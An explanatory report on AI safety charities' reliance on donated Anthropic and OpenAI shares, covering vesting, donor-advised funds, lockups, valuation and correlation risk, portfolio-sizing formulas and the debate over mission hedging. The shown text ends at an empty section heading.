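# AI safety funding that depends on AI company shares: valuation, liquidity and correlation risks

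## How company shares turn into grants for AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of it happens inside AI companies and some in charities, which test models, study how to control them, train researchers and advise governments. Much of the new money these charities expect is currently lab equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models. Most of it is in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed on the stock market in November 2026, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is still private.

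The sums are very large by the standards of the field. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Coefficient Giving, a long-standing funder of AI safety, has directed a little over $8 billion across all its causes since 2014. Ransohoff's figure is rough, though, and counts money that donors intend to give. That money must pass through several steps before it reaches a charity, and at each one it can shrink, be delayed or go elsewhere.

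Anthropic's listing shows that a large share offering can give existing shareholders little cash to donate. The company and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. The offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock at the same price in a private sale. That price valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion. Yet existing holders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering, for just under $2 billion, and Anthropic received the rest. The listing gave most prospective donors a public price for their shares and the prospect of a market to sell them in, rather than cash.

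### From a share to a grant

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in its early years, took part of her pay in stock and wants to support AI safety charities. Her shares first have to vest, meaning they become hers in instalments while she stays at the company, usually over about four years at American technology firms. If she leaves before an instalment vests, she forfeits it and can't donate it.

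She then pledges 10,000 vested shares through the company's donation programme. According to plan documents filed before the listing and reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic matches such pledges three-for-one for longer-serving staff and one-for-one for newer staff. Her 10,000 shares bring in 30,000 more, so at $83 a share her pledge of $830,000 becomes $3.32 million. A newer colleague who pledged the same number would direct $1.66 million. The company pays its match in Class N stock, which has no vote but the same economic rights as the ordinary Class A shares, and which generally converts into Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Because the match is also lab equity, its value rises and falls with that of her own gift. Unless the terms of her pledge bind her, charities could lose four shares for every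 one she decides to keep, her own and three from the match.

To turn the pledge into a gift, she has to move the shares out of her own name. She might give them irrevocably to a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account at a public charity from which she can later recommend grants. Anthropic works with DAF providers such as Daffy. Or she might set up a private foundation, a charity usually funded by one donor or family. US law applies stricter rules to foundations on annual payout and on owning businesses. A DAF is easier to run, but it has no annual payout requirement, so her gift can sit in the account for years. A transfer may also separate the shares from their votes. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) found two irrevocable proxies among the contracts that Anthropic published with its S-1, the registration document for the listing. These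 proxies give chief executive Dario Amodei the votes of charities holding Anthropic stock.

She and the DAF may not be able to sell the shares yet. A private company's shares don't trade on a public market, so staff often wait for a tender offer, a sale in which the company lets staff and other holders sell a limited number of shares at a set price. Anthropic opened one in February 2026, soon after a funding round at a $380 billion valuation, and let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* That limit was about 1.6% of the company's value.

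A listing brings a different restriction called a lockup, a period during which existing holders may not sell their shares and often may not give them away. Most holders of Anthropic stock face a lockup of up to 180 days, and many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If our engineer did not move her shares before the listing, the lockup may now be delaying both the gift and the sale.

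When the restriction ends, the holder still has to decide whether to sell. Many holders become free to sell at about the same time, and if a large number do so at once, they may push down the price. Others will prefer to wait. Transformer reported in March that buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell, since many employees thought the company was worth more than its current price. A donor who shares that view can give her stock away in good faith and still hope that the DAF holds on to it. The charities that eventually receive the money are exposed to Anthropic's share price until the stock is sold, and then only to whatever the holder buys with the proceeds.

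The last step is the grant, which depends mostly on people's choices. David Callahan, founder of the publication Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that among the very rich "there's a tendency toward modest giving or inaction" early on, because they are busy and choosing takes time. The engineer may also choose another cause. If she follows GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with Anthropic's staff and their friends in effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most good per dollar), her money may go to malaria medicine and bed nets. Some safety charities also restrict whose money they accept. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or people with whom it works directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large labs.

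### Valuation, liquidity and correlation

Valuation risk is uncertainty about how much money the shares will produce. Reports of large pledges nearly always give the paper value, which is the number of shares multiplied by the latest price. The engineer's $3.32 million is a paper value. Charities depend on the spendable value, which is the cash that reaches working charities after dilution (the company issues new shares, so each old one represents a smaller part of it), delay, selling costs and broken pledges. The paper value can also change quickly. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $87.64 on its third, so the value of the engineer's 40,000 matched shares fell from $4.46 million to $3.51 million in less than a week.

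Liquidity risk is uncertainty about when shares will become cash. A charity pays salaries every month, so it can run out of money while its supporters hold valuable shares they cannot yet sell. Liquidity risk also adds to valuation risk, because if a holder cannot sell for six months, the price can fall in that time.

Correlation risk is the chance that several funders lose money together. Correlation ranges from -1, where two things always move in opposite directions, through 0, where they have no linear relation, to 1, where they move in step. A charity with five donors is normally safer than one with a single donor, because the five seldom all have a bad year at once. If all five hold their wealth in Anthropic stock, that safety mostly disappears. Adding a donor who holds OpenAI shares helps only to the extent that the two companies' share values move differently, and a slump in demand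 for AI or a rise in borrowing costs could lower both.

### Who holds the shares

The table below compares the main pools, with the Anthropic shares valued at the listing price of $83. All dollar figures are paper values.

| Pool | Approximate size | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' pledges, with the company match | 800 million shares, $66 billion | None in common; donors choose |
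| Anthropic co-founders' 80% pledges | 1.35 billion shares, $112 billion | "Philanthropic causes"; recipients undecided |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, $70 billion | Public benefit, with AI's effect on jobs as an example |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, $130 billion | Health and "AI resilience" as first areas |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's former Anthropic stake | Undisclosed | None stated |

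The three Anthropic pools with size estimates add up to about three billion shares, roughly a sixth of the company. Nobody has publicly promised any of these pools to AI safety specifically. People expect safety charities to benefit because of who the donors are and what they have cared about in the past.

That inference is most plausible for employees. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The news site TechCrunch, whose estimate Canelakes reports, put their pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at roughly $53 billion when the stock was at $95. The match is about 2.3 times the pledges, which suggests that longer-serving staff with the three-for-one match account for around two thirds of the pledged stock. These staff joined when the company was small and its ties to the safety community were closest. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and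 co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, has written that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for groups that might review AI companies' safety claims. Some critics object that such donors will favour charities whose views suit the company. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, judged that campaigners such as PauseAI were unlikely to receive much of the money.

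Anthropic pays the match in stock rather than cash, so its other shareholders bear the cost. At $95 a share, $53 billion is about 560 million shares, or some 3% of the company. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors before the listing included a non-cash expense for this giving.

The co-founders' pledges are larger and vaguer. The seven hold about 1.69 billion shares, and each has promised 80% of their stake to philanthropy, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The lower figure in that title is based on the share price in the last private funding round. Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable. A co-founder can give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still help direct the special share that carries 50.1% of the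 general shareholder vote, so loss of control, one reason founders often put off giving, hardly applies. The causes the seven will support are harder to predict. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, though its name might suggest an independent charity. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose this form so that the Fund could move between kinds of giving. The Fund might make large donations to established nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic says that research on AI safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) belongs in the company itself, because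 that work also has commercial value. It also rules out using the Fund's stock for lobbying or political giving, which excludes some of the work safety advocates do. The Fund could still make a grant to an outside safety group, but such groups have little reason to budget for one.

The Fund began with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price, which would put the first possible addition at $124.50 a share. This rule enlarges the Fund when the stock does well and adds nothing when it falls, so the Fund's wealth depends more on Anthropic's success than it would with a fixed stake. Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending from the Fund.

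OpenAI's version is older, and the company does not own it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, holds 26% of the business, a stake worth about $130 billion according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). That figure implies that OpenAI as a whole is worth $500 billion, but there is no public market to check this against. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it named health and "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI, as the first two areas for the foundation's money. Of the pools in the table, this one has the clearest stated link to safety, though only for part of its spending.

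Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Tuna, his wife, invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that, according to a spokesperson, they moved the stake in 2025 to a nonprofit they have not named, so that they would not profit from it personally. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. No other holder in the table has funded AI safety for as long. Coefficient Giving also supports global health and animal welfare, and the couple have not said publicly which causes the Anthropic shares will fund. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and has asked other funders to contribute, but many of the most likely new funders own Anthropic stock.

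### Four views of what donors should do

There are four broad positions on this problem. Some people say holders should sell as early as they can and spread the money across many assets, because no field should depend on the share price of one or two companies. Others would keep a large holding as a mission hedge, meaning an asset that gains value in the worlds where the cause needs money most. They argue that fast AI progress would raise both the danger and the share price. A third group cares more about when donors make grants than about what they invest in, and its members disagree about whether a dollar does more for safety now or after the expected increase in funding. A fourth group would focus less on donors' investments and more on protecting grantees, so that a charity can survive a bad year for its funders.

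Writers on this kind of funding disagree about how much cash the shares would yield, how soon holders can sell, and what tax and charity law lets them do in the meantime. They also disagree about whether a fall in AI stocks would come when safety work needs money most or least, and how much to infer from earlier charities whose main funder's fortune collapsed.

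## The case for selling early and spreading the money

Donors who favor selling lab equity as soon as the rules allow usually argue from diminishing returns. A funder makes its best grants first, so when its budget grows, the extra money goes to weaker ones. Losing a billion dollars therefore does more harm than gaining a billion does good.

In global health, GiveWell recently lowered its funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will make a grant, from eight times its benchmark to six. Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, attributes this to the arrival of more money. Lewars, who advises large donors, expects AI safety to be very well funded next year too. Safety grantmakers have no measure as precise as GiveWell's, so they can only guess how fast the value of their grants will fall as funding grows.

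### A share that doubles or halves

A common assumption is that the value of spending grows like the logarithm of the budget. Each doubling of the budget then adds the same value, so going from $100 million to $200 million is worth as much as going from $200 million to $400 million.

Suppose a field keeps its whole $1 billion budget in one company's shares, which are equally likely to double or halve in price. It ends up with either $2 billion or $500 million. The average is $1.25 billion, an expected gain of 25% in money. On the logarithmic curve, though, the doubling adds as much value as the halving takes away, so the expected gain in value is zero. The field would do better to accept a guaranteed $1.1 billion, even though that is $150 million less than the average.

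Repeating the bet widens the gap. After ten rounds the expected budget is about 9.3 times the starting budget, but the median outcome is five doublings and five halvings, which leaves the field with its original budget. Nearly all the expected money comes from a few outcomes with very large budgets, where an extra dollar does the least good.

Extra money loses value faster than the logarithmic curve implies if safety work is short of capable people and good projects. It loses value more slowly if very large sums make new kinds of work possible, such as research that needs a lot of computing power. Economists describe how quickly extra money loses value with a number called risk aversion, which is 0 when every dollar does equal good, 1 for the logarithmic curve, and above 1 when value falls faster than that.

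### How much of the stock to keep

The standard formula for the best share of wealth to hold in a risky asset is:

share in the risky asset = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is how much more the asset earns than a safe one, such as Treasury bills (short-term US government debt). Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely yearly returns spread around their average. Suppose Anthropic stock has a volatility of 70%, and therefore a variance of 0.49, and the donor's risk aversion is 1. An expected excess return of 10% a year then justifies holding about 20% of wealth in the stock (0.10 ÷ 0.49), and an expected excess return of 40% justifies about 80%.

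| Assumptions | 10% excess return | 20% excess return | 40% excess return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% volatility, risk aversion 1 | 20% | 41% | 82% |
| 70% volatility, risk aversion 2 | 10% | 20% | 41% |
| 50% volatility, risk aversion 1 | 40% | 80% | 160% |

A result above 100% means that the donor should borrow to buy more of the stock.

Volatility matters too, but several months of daily prices give a fair estimate of it. The expected return is much harder to estimate. With 70% volatility, a ten-year average return has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so it is hard to tell a stock with a 10% excess return from one with 40%. Two donors can therefore agree about the risk and the value of safety grants but disagree about whether to sell a fifth of their shares or four fifths.

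Keeping all the stock can lose a donor more than selling too much of it. On the logarithmic curve, a portfolio's long-run growth above the safe rate is roughly the stock's share of the portfolio times its excess return, minus half the stock's variance times the square of that share. If the excess return is 10%, a donor who keeps everything in the stock trails Treasury bills by about 14.5% a year, while one who keeps 20% beats them by about 1%. If the excess return is 40%, the donor who keeps 20% beats Treasury bills by 7% a year, compared with 16% for the best choice. A donor who finds the two returns equally likely should use their average, 25%, and keep about half.

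### What single stocks have returned

In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) calculated the buy-and-hold return on each of 29,754 US stocks over the time it was listed between 1926 and 2025. The mean return was 30,621%, but the median was −6.9%. About 59% of firms left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have, and 46 firms produced half of the $91 trillion in net gains. According to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Hank Bessembinder's 100-Year Study Shows Most Stocks Don't Even Beat Cash*, 27.6% of the stocks kept pace with the overall market.

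A count like this includes many tiny companies, whereas Anthropic is one of the largest in the world. *Underperformance of Concentrated Stock Positions* (Petajisto, 2023) excludes the tiny ones by covering at most the 3,000 largest US stocks in each month from 1926 to 2022. The median stock trailed the market by 7.9% over the next ten years. Among stocks whose returns over the previous five years were in the top fifth, which resemble Anthropic more closely, the median trailed by 17.8%. The largest firms trailed by more than mid-sized ones. Morgan Stanley Investment Management, which sells diversified funds, supported the research.

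In Petajisto's data the simple average across stocks beat the market, and the formula uses the average, so these medians don't show that single stocks have low expected returns. A few enormous winners pull the average far above the typical result, the same lopsided pattern as with the share that doubles or halves. A donor who thought every dollar did equal good could accept those odds, but they become a reason to sell when each extra dollar does less good than the last.

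The record of very large companies is mixed. Novel Investor's *When Size Falls Short* reports Bessembinder's calculation that moving into the single largest US stock every year from 1971 to 2025 returned 7.71% a year, against 11.30% for all the stocks in the S&P 500. Over 55 years, one dollar would grow to about $59 at the first rate and $361 at the second. The last decade looks better for very large companies. Between 2017 and 2025, 13 firms produced half of the net gains, and Bessembinder says in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Best investments over the last 100 years?* (2026) that this concentration has been accelerating.

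A stock can do very well in the end and still fall far enough on the way to ruin a charity's budget. *Drawdowns and Recoveries* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2025) measured the worst fall of each of more than 6,500 US stocks between 1985 and 2024. The median was 85%, compared with 58% for the S&P 500, and about 54% of the stocks never regained their earlier peak. The stock figures leave out companies that went bankrupt or were delisted, so they understate the danger. The six companies that created the most wealth for shareholders had worst falls averaging 80%. Amazon lost 95% between December 1999 and October 2001. Even among the 20 best performers, the median stock took more than four years to regain its peak, and few charities could wait that long for a grant.

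Researchers at J.P. Morgan define a catastrophic loss as a fall of at least 70% from which a stock has not recovered. An earlier edition of their study, quoted by the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor, found that more than 40% of all companies that had ever been in the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the US market, had suffered one. Insiders may not see such a loss coming. *The Agony & the Ecstasy* (2024), the bank's more recent edition, reports that 54% of the companies that later collapsed were profitable when their shares peaked, and that most analysts were recommending them. Mauboussin and Callahan work at Morgan Stanley, and both banks earn fees from helping wealthy people diversify, but the falls are a matter of public record.

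### What happens after a listing

New listings have, on average, returned less than the market. Ritter (2025), in *Initial Public Offerings*, followed 9,181 companies that listed in the US between 1980 and 2023. Investors who bought at the first day's closing price earned an average of 19.4% over the next three years, 20.2 percentage points less than the market. Carson Group's *The Summer of Mega-IPOs* gives almost the same gap, 20.5 points, in newer figures.

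Most of that shortfall comes from small companies, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic. Among the 835 firms with yearly sales of at least $1 billion, the shortfall was only 1.8 points. Technology firms with sales above $100 million beat the market by 13.7 points, excluding those that listed in 1999 and 2000. That exclusion matters a lot to a donor worried about an AI bubble, because companies of all kinds that listed in those two years lost 53% on average over the following three. Wealth Professional's *IPOs* finds no sign that the ten largest listings in history did badly, but ten cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

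Even the favourable figure for technology firms supports only a modest holding. Beating the market by 13.7 points over three years is about 3% a year. Bessembinder calculates that the market itself returned 6.8% a year more than Treasury bills over the past century, so the combined excess return is roughly 10% a year. At 70% volatility and risk aversion of 1, the formula gives a holding of about a fifth of one's wealth.

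The spread of returns also matters. Ritter looked at 3,876 companies that had sales of at least $100 million when they listed between 1975 and 2020. Over three years, about 20% of the stocks more than doubled, and nearly 25% lost more than half their value.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that no company in these samples grew as Anthropic has. It was worth $4.1 billion in the spring of 2023, according to Fortune (2026), and about $1.5 trillion at its listing. Lewars notes that many staff kept their shares when they could have sold in April, and a later valuation put the company at $965 billion. Those staff have more to give away today than if they had sold in April and bought an index fund.

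That history is weaker evidence about the future now that the stock is listed. While Anthropic was private, few outsiders could buy its shares, so the price could stay too low for years even if employees recognized that it was. Today almost any investor can buy the shares. Expecting an excess return of 40% a year means believing that the market badly underprices one of the world's most closely watched companies. Employees may know enough to justify that belief, but it is much stronger than the belief that Anthropic will do well, which the price already reflects.

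### Why the whole field's exposure matters

Some small donors argue that none of this applies to them. They reason that an engineer with $1 million to give can't noticeably change the field's total budget, so her gains and losses don't run into diminishing returns. Other donors will diversify, so she should choose whatever has the highest expected return.

The argument works only if the other donors diversify. Suppose the rest of the field has $10 billion, with 80% in one stock that will double or halve with equal probability and the rest in cash. The field will end up with either $18 billion or $6 billion, and on the logarithmic curve a dollar does three times as much good in the second case. If the engineer holds the same stock, she will have $2 million when money is plentiful and $500,000 when it is scarce. Her gift then does 12.5% less good on average than $1 million in cash, even though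 its expected value is 25% higher.

If everybody else held only cash, the stock would do 25% more good than cash, and a small donor would be right to keep it. If the rest of the field had half its money in the stock, which is also the best share for the field as a whole in this example, stock and cash would do equal good. A small donor should therefore look at what the field already owns before deciding what to hold. Lewars similarly argues that if AI valuations crashed, most of the movement's funding would fall at once, and only donors who had diversified would have money to give when it was worth the most.

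Donors have discussed since March 2026 a claim that most longtermist wealth is in Anthropic shares. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and many of them see AI safety as a leading cause. Nobody can check the claim directly, because it depends on how much of the pledged stock will go to longtermist work. The employees' and co-founders' pledges, with the company match, are worth about $178 billion at the listing price. If only a tenth of that went to longtermist causes, it would be nearly $18 billion, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

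The claim has probably become more accurate since March. In January, Forbes put each co-founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, as Fortune reported. At $83 a share, the average co-founder's stake is worth about $20 billion. If Anthropic shares made up two thirds of longtermist wealth in March and have since tripled in price, while the value of all other assets stayed the same, they now make up six sevenths of it.

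The claim concerns money that donors may give in future, and much of the field's present funding comes through Coefficient Giving. The claim also depends on excluding the OpenAI Foundation. If the foundation spent a substantial part of its $130 billion on work that longtermists value, Anthropic's share of the total might drop below half. The field's funding would hardly be safer, though, because OpenAI's shares could fall together with Anthropic's.

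With a logarithmic curve and 70% volatility, the formula supports holding six sevenths in Anthropic stock only if the stock's expected excess return is about 42% a year. At that rate the company's expected value would reach nearly $9 trillion within five years. Someone could still defend the holding without expecting such a high return, on the ground that the shares pay off when the need for safety work is high.

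Donors can reduce their exposure without selling every share. Petajisto calculates that a single stock making up a tenth of an otherwise diversified portfolio raises the portfolio's volatility from 15% to 15.5% at most. What donors buy with the proceeds matters more. Lewars notes that semiconductor and AI hardware stocks lost more than $1 trillion of value in July. A donor who sells Anthropic shares to buy chipmakers may therefore still lose money at the same time as everyone else. The lockup delays sales for many employees, although collars and swaps may let some holders cut their risk sooner. Until the lockup ends, donors whose money is already in other assets can help most by keeping it out of AI stocks.

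## The case for holding AI shares as a hedge

A donor who accepts the argument for diversifying may still want to keep AI shares if a dollar spent on AI safety does more good when AI companies prosper. This is the idea behind mission hedging. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* quotes Karnofsky, who describes the aim as having "more money in worlds where money is relatively more valuable". According to *AI stocks could crash*, some AI safety donors were deliberately hedging this way in 2024.

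*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017) gives the first formal model. In one of its examples, a charity that fights lung cancer holds more tobacco stock than an ordinary investor would. If smoking rises, the stock does well and the charity has more money to help people quit. The charity loses money if smoking falls, but it also has less to do.

In the model, a foundation invests its endowment, a shock changes both share prices and the level of the harmful activity, and the foundation then spends what it has. Moving a dollar from one asset into another changes the expected good it does by:

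average value of a dollar × difference in expected returns + covariance of the value of a dollar with the difference in returns

Covariance is positive when two things tend to be above their averages at the same time. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of the risks specific to one company, but a foundation may want more of those risks if its dollars do more good when the harmful activity is greater. Roth Tran gives two reasons this might be true. Each extra unit of harm may be worse than the last, as when a species loses the final part of its habitat, or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem, as with a campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit.

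*A generalized strategy of mission hedging* (Hillebrandt, 2018) extended the idea to AI and other causes, and illustrated it with climate change. In its example, a $1 million endowment in fossil fuel stocks earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while a diversified endowment earns $50,000 either way. Each $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life under mild warming and 100 under severe warming. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the fossil fuel endowment buys 3,050 healthy years on average and the diversified one 2,750, even though the fossil fuel endowment earns $15,000 less on average.

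### A two-state example for AI

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. A dollar in AI shares becomes $1.80 if it advances fast and $0.20 if it advances slowly, while a dollar in a safe asset stays a dollar. Both have an average payoff of $1, so the shares are no better as an investment. Suppose also that a dollar spent on AI safety does three times as much good if AI advances fast.

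| Holding | Fast state | Slow state | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 1.8 × 3 = 5.4 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 2.8 |
| All safe asset | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2.0 |

The table assumes that value rises in proportion to money. If value follows the logarithmic curve instead, the best holding is about 63% shares, which leaves the donor with $1.50 in the fast state and $0.50 in the slow one. That is as good as starting with 14% more money and holding only the safe asset. Holding only shares is as good as starting with 4% more and holding only the safe asset.

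If the need is three times greater in the slow state instead, the shares score 1.2 and the safe asset scores 2.0, so the donor should hold no shares. *When to diversify?* makes the general point that mission-correlated investing can be a reason either to diversify or to make concentrated bets. Many donors will be unsure which state has the greater need. On the logarithmic curve, a donor who is 70% confident that the need is greater in the fast state should hold 25% in shares, and a donor who thinks the two are equally likely should hold none.

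The main reason to expect that safety funding will be needed more when AI progresses quickly comes from Dickens (2022), in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. He compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn. When there is plenty of time, somebody else would probably draw a crucial idea later anyway, so funding it now adds little. When time is short, the same idea is more likely to go undiscovered without the donor's money. Dickens also gives an argument for the opposite view. If safety depends on finishing a certain amount of research before advanced AI arrives, very fast progress may put that target out of reach, so an extra dollar achieves less. Governments and new donors may also step in as the danger becomes obvious, which would make each existing donor's money less important.

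Nobody has measured how much more a dollar is worth in the fast state, and the estimated benefit of the hedge depends heavily on that figure. Readers of Hillebrandt's essay built a spreadsheet that assumed a dollar was worth ten times as much in that state, which made the hedge equivalent to an extra return of 2% a year. When one of them allowed for the extra volatility of AI stocks, the gain became a loss of 1.1%. With a hundredfold difference instead of a tenfold one, the loss became a gain of 24%.

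The hedge also makes sense only for donors committed to the cause. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that her approach was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". An Anthropic employee who may end up funding bed nets has little reason to expect that money to do three times as much good when AI advances quickly.

The portfolio formula used earlier to find the best holding needs one extra term to include the hedge:

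share in the risky asset = (expected excess return + covariance of the return with need) ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

Need here means how much good a dollar of safety funding does relative to its average, before diminishing returns. In the example, the share's return is 80% above or below its average and need is 50% above or below its own, so their covariance is 0.40. Dividing that by the variance of the share's return, 0.64, gives the holding of 63%. The hedge is therefore equivalent to an extra expected return of 40%.

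AI shares work as a hedge only if their value rises with the danger from AI, donors can use the money in time, and the shares keep their value in the disaster itself.

### How well AI shares track the danger

The share in the example follows AI progress perfectly. If the correlation is only 0.3, the best holding falls from 63% to 19%, and the benefit of the hedge falls from the equivalent of having about 14% more money to about 1% more.

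Dickens compared an index of semiconductor stocks with three measures of AI progress and found correlations of 0.17 with scores on AI tests, 0.33 with a measure based on the computing power used for training, and 0.52 with one based on the size of models. The S&P 500's correlations with the same measures were 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50, so two of the three were almost as high. Across all US industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its stock returns averaged 0.21, and was close to zero once he subtracted the movement of the whole market. He concluded that a correlation of 0.5 was about the best a donor could hope for. He also estimated that the yearly volatility of AI progress was between 4% and 20%.

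If need rises in proportion to AI progress, these figures imply a small hedge. With a correlation of 0.3 and volatility of 15% for progress and 70% for Anthropic's stock, the covariance is about 0.03, which is equivalent to about three extra percentage points of return a year. At a risk aversion of 1, that justifies putting another 6% of wealth in the stock. At the top of Dickens's ranges, the figures are seven points and 14%.

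That falls far short of the six sevenths that longtermist donors may now hold in Anthropic. To justify that share with an ordinary excess return of 10% a year, the hedge would have to be worth another 32 percentage points a year. Even if the correlation between the shares and the value of a safety dollar were 0.5, that value would need a volatility of about 90% a year, meaning it would often double or halve within about a year.

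Dickens also compared the hedge with a diversified global portfolio of stocks and bonds, assuming that the donor could borrow to invest more. A dollar did more good in the hedge only if the correlation was high enough:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation was enough |

He gave a 70% chance that safety donors should not add to their mission hedges. His starting portfolio contained no hedge, and the first dollar of hedging does the most good, so the case against adding more is stronger for donors who already own a lot of AI stock. But he found that donors who cannot borrow should probably hedge, because much of the diversified portfolio's advantage came from borrowing.

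These estimates date from a time when AI was a small part of the business of companies like Google and no leading AI-only lab had listed shares. Anthropic's stock should follow AI progress more closely, but it has traded only since November, far too short a time to measure the correlation. Dickens also warned that progress could become much more volatile than his mostly historical data suggested.

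A single company's shares are likely to be a worse hedge than a basket. Suppose a basket of AI stocks has a volatility of 40% and a correlation of 0.5 with AI progress. Suppose also that Anthropic's stock moves with the basket but also moves for unrelated reasons, which bring its volatility to 70%. Its correlation with progress is only about 0.29. If progress has a volatility of 15%, hedging justifies putting 19% of wealth in the basket but only 6% in Anthropic.

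If a less careful rival overtook Anthropic, the danger from AI might also rise while Anthropic's shares fell. A donor who thinks Anthropic is the most responsible of the leading companies has particular reason to worry about this, because the donor's money would shrink just as the company with the better safety practices lost influence. In reply to a comment on his essay, Hillebrandt also advised donors to diversify within the hedge.

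A basket of AI shares doesn't have to include lab equity. In a comment on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* (2025), one reader calculated that a mix of Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, doubled with borrowed money, had returned about 64% a year since 2021. The reader admitted choosing the stocks with hindsight, so the figure is no guide to future returns. But it shows that outsiders could get large exposure to AI progress through listed companies, and could sell whenever they liked.

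### Whether the money arrives in time

A hedge is useless if it pays out too late for the money to be spent. In the two-state example, if there is an even chance that the fast state leaves no time to spend the money, the best holding of AI shares falls from 63% to 25%. If the chance is two thirds, the best holding falls to zero, because a dollar then does no more good on average in the fast state than in the slow one.

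How likely this is depends on the speed of takeoff, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff could push up share prices years before the greatest danger, while a fast one might leave only weeks between the two. Hillebrandt notes that the value of an intervention may first rise with a company's share price and then fall as it becomes too late to act. Dickens tried a model in which faster progress also leaves less time for investments to grow, and found no reasonable assumptions that favoured hedging.

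Selling restrictions and hiring add further delay. If AI made a sudden leap this winter, the lockup would delay many Anthropic employees' gifts until spring, and a charity would then need months to recruit researchers. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill expects donors in a period of explosive AI progress to be able to buy the work of AI systems that fully substitute for people. A grant could then fund research almost at once, without the delay of hiring.

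The reply in the same essay is that humans may already have lost their influence by the time AI systems can do all this work. A commenter on the essay quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that by the time late money arrives, either the cause will be lost or "funding will be abundant". Another commenter defends MacAskill, arguing that futures in which humanity survives could differ greatly in quality, so money could still do a lot of good after the risk of extinction has passed. That argument is much weaker for a donor who cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe, because the money has to arrive before the catastrophe.

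### Whether the shares survive the disaster

Hillebrandt quotes the saying "You cannot short the apocalypse", meaning that no investor can collect on a bet that the world will end. The hedge can pay only while the danger is growing and the companies are still thriving.

Smaller disasters could also weaken the hedge. If an AI system helped somebody carry out a deadly attack, governments might shut down the most capable models, and demand for safety work would jump as the shares collapsed. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* (2026) argues that this is the usual case, because money is needed most in scenarios where artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) goes badly, and AI shares would crash in those same scenarios. It also mentions the counterargument that a crash is more likely to mean AI has turned out less capable than investors hoped.

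Both claims can be true. Most crashes might come from disappointing technology, while the shares still crash in a large fraction of the worlds where need is greatest. The hedge's value depends on how often the shares fall when AI is advancing fast. Suppose a disaster cuts the payoff from $1.80 to $0.20 in some of the example's fast cases, and everything else stays the same. The best holding drops from 63% to 16% if this happens in a quarter of those cases, and to zero if it happens in a third.

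Accidents don't always hurt share prices much. Hillebrandt points out that deaths involving self-driving cars had not shaken investors' confidence in the technology. Still, an accident could make the share price crash, so a mission hedger needs a plan for selling as the danger and the price rise. An employee who keeps the shares because the company is doing well could still own all of them when a disaster happens.

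### Who else owns the hedge

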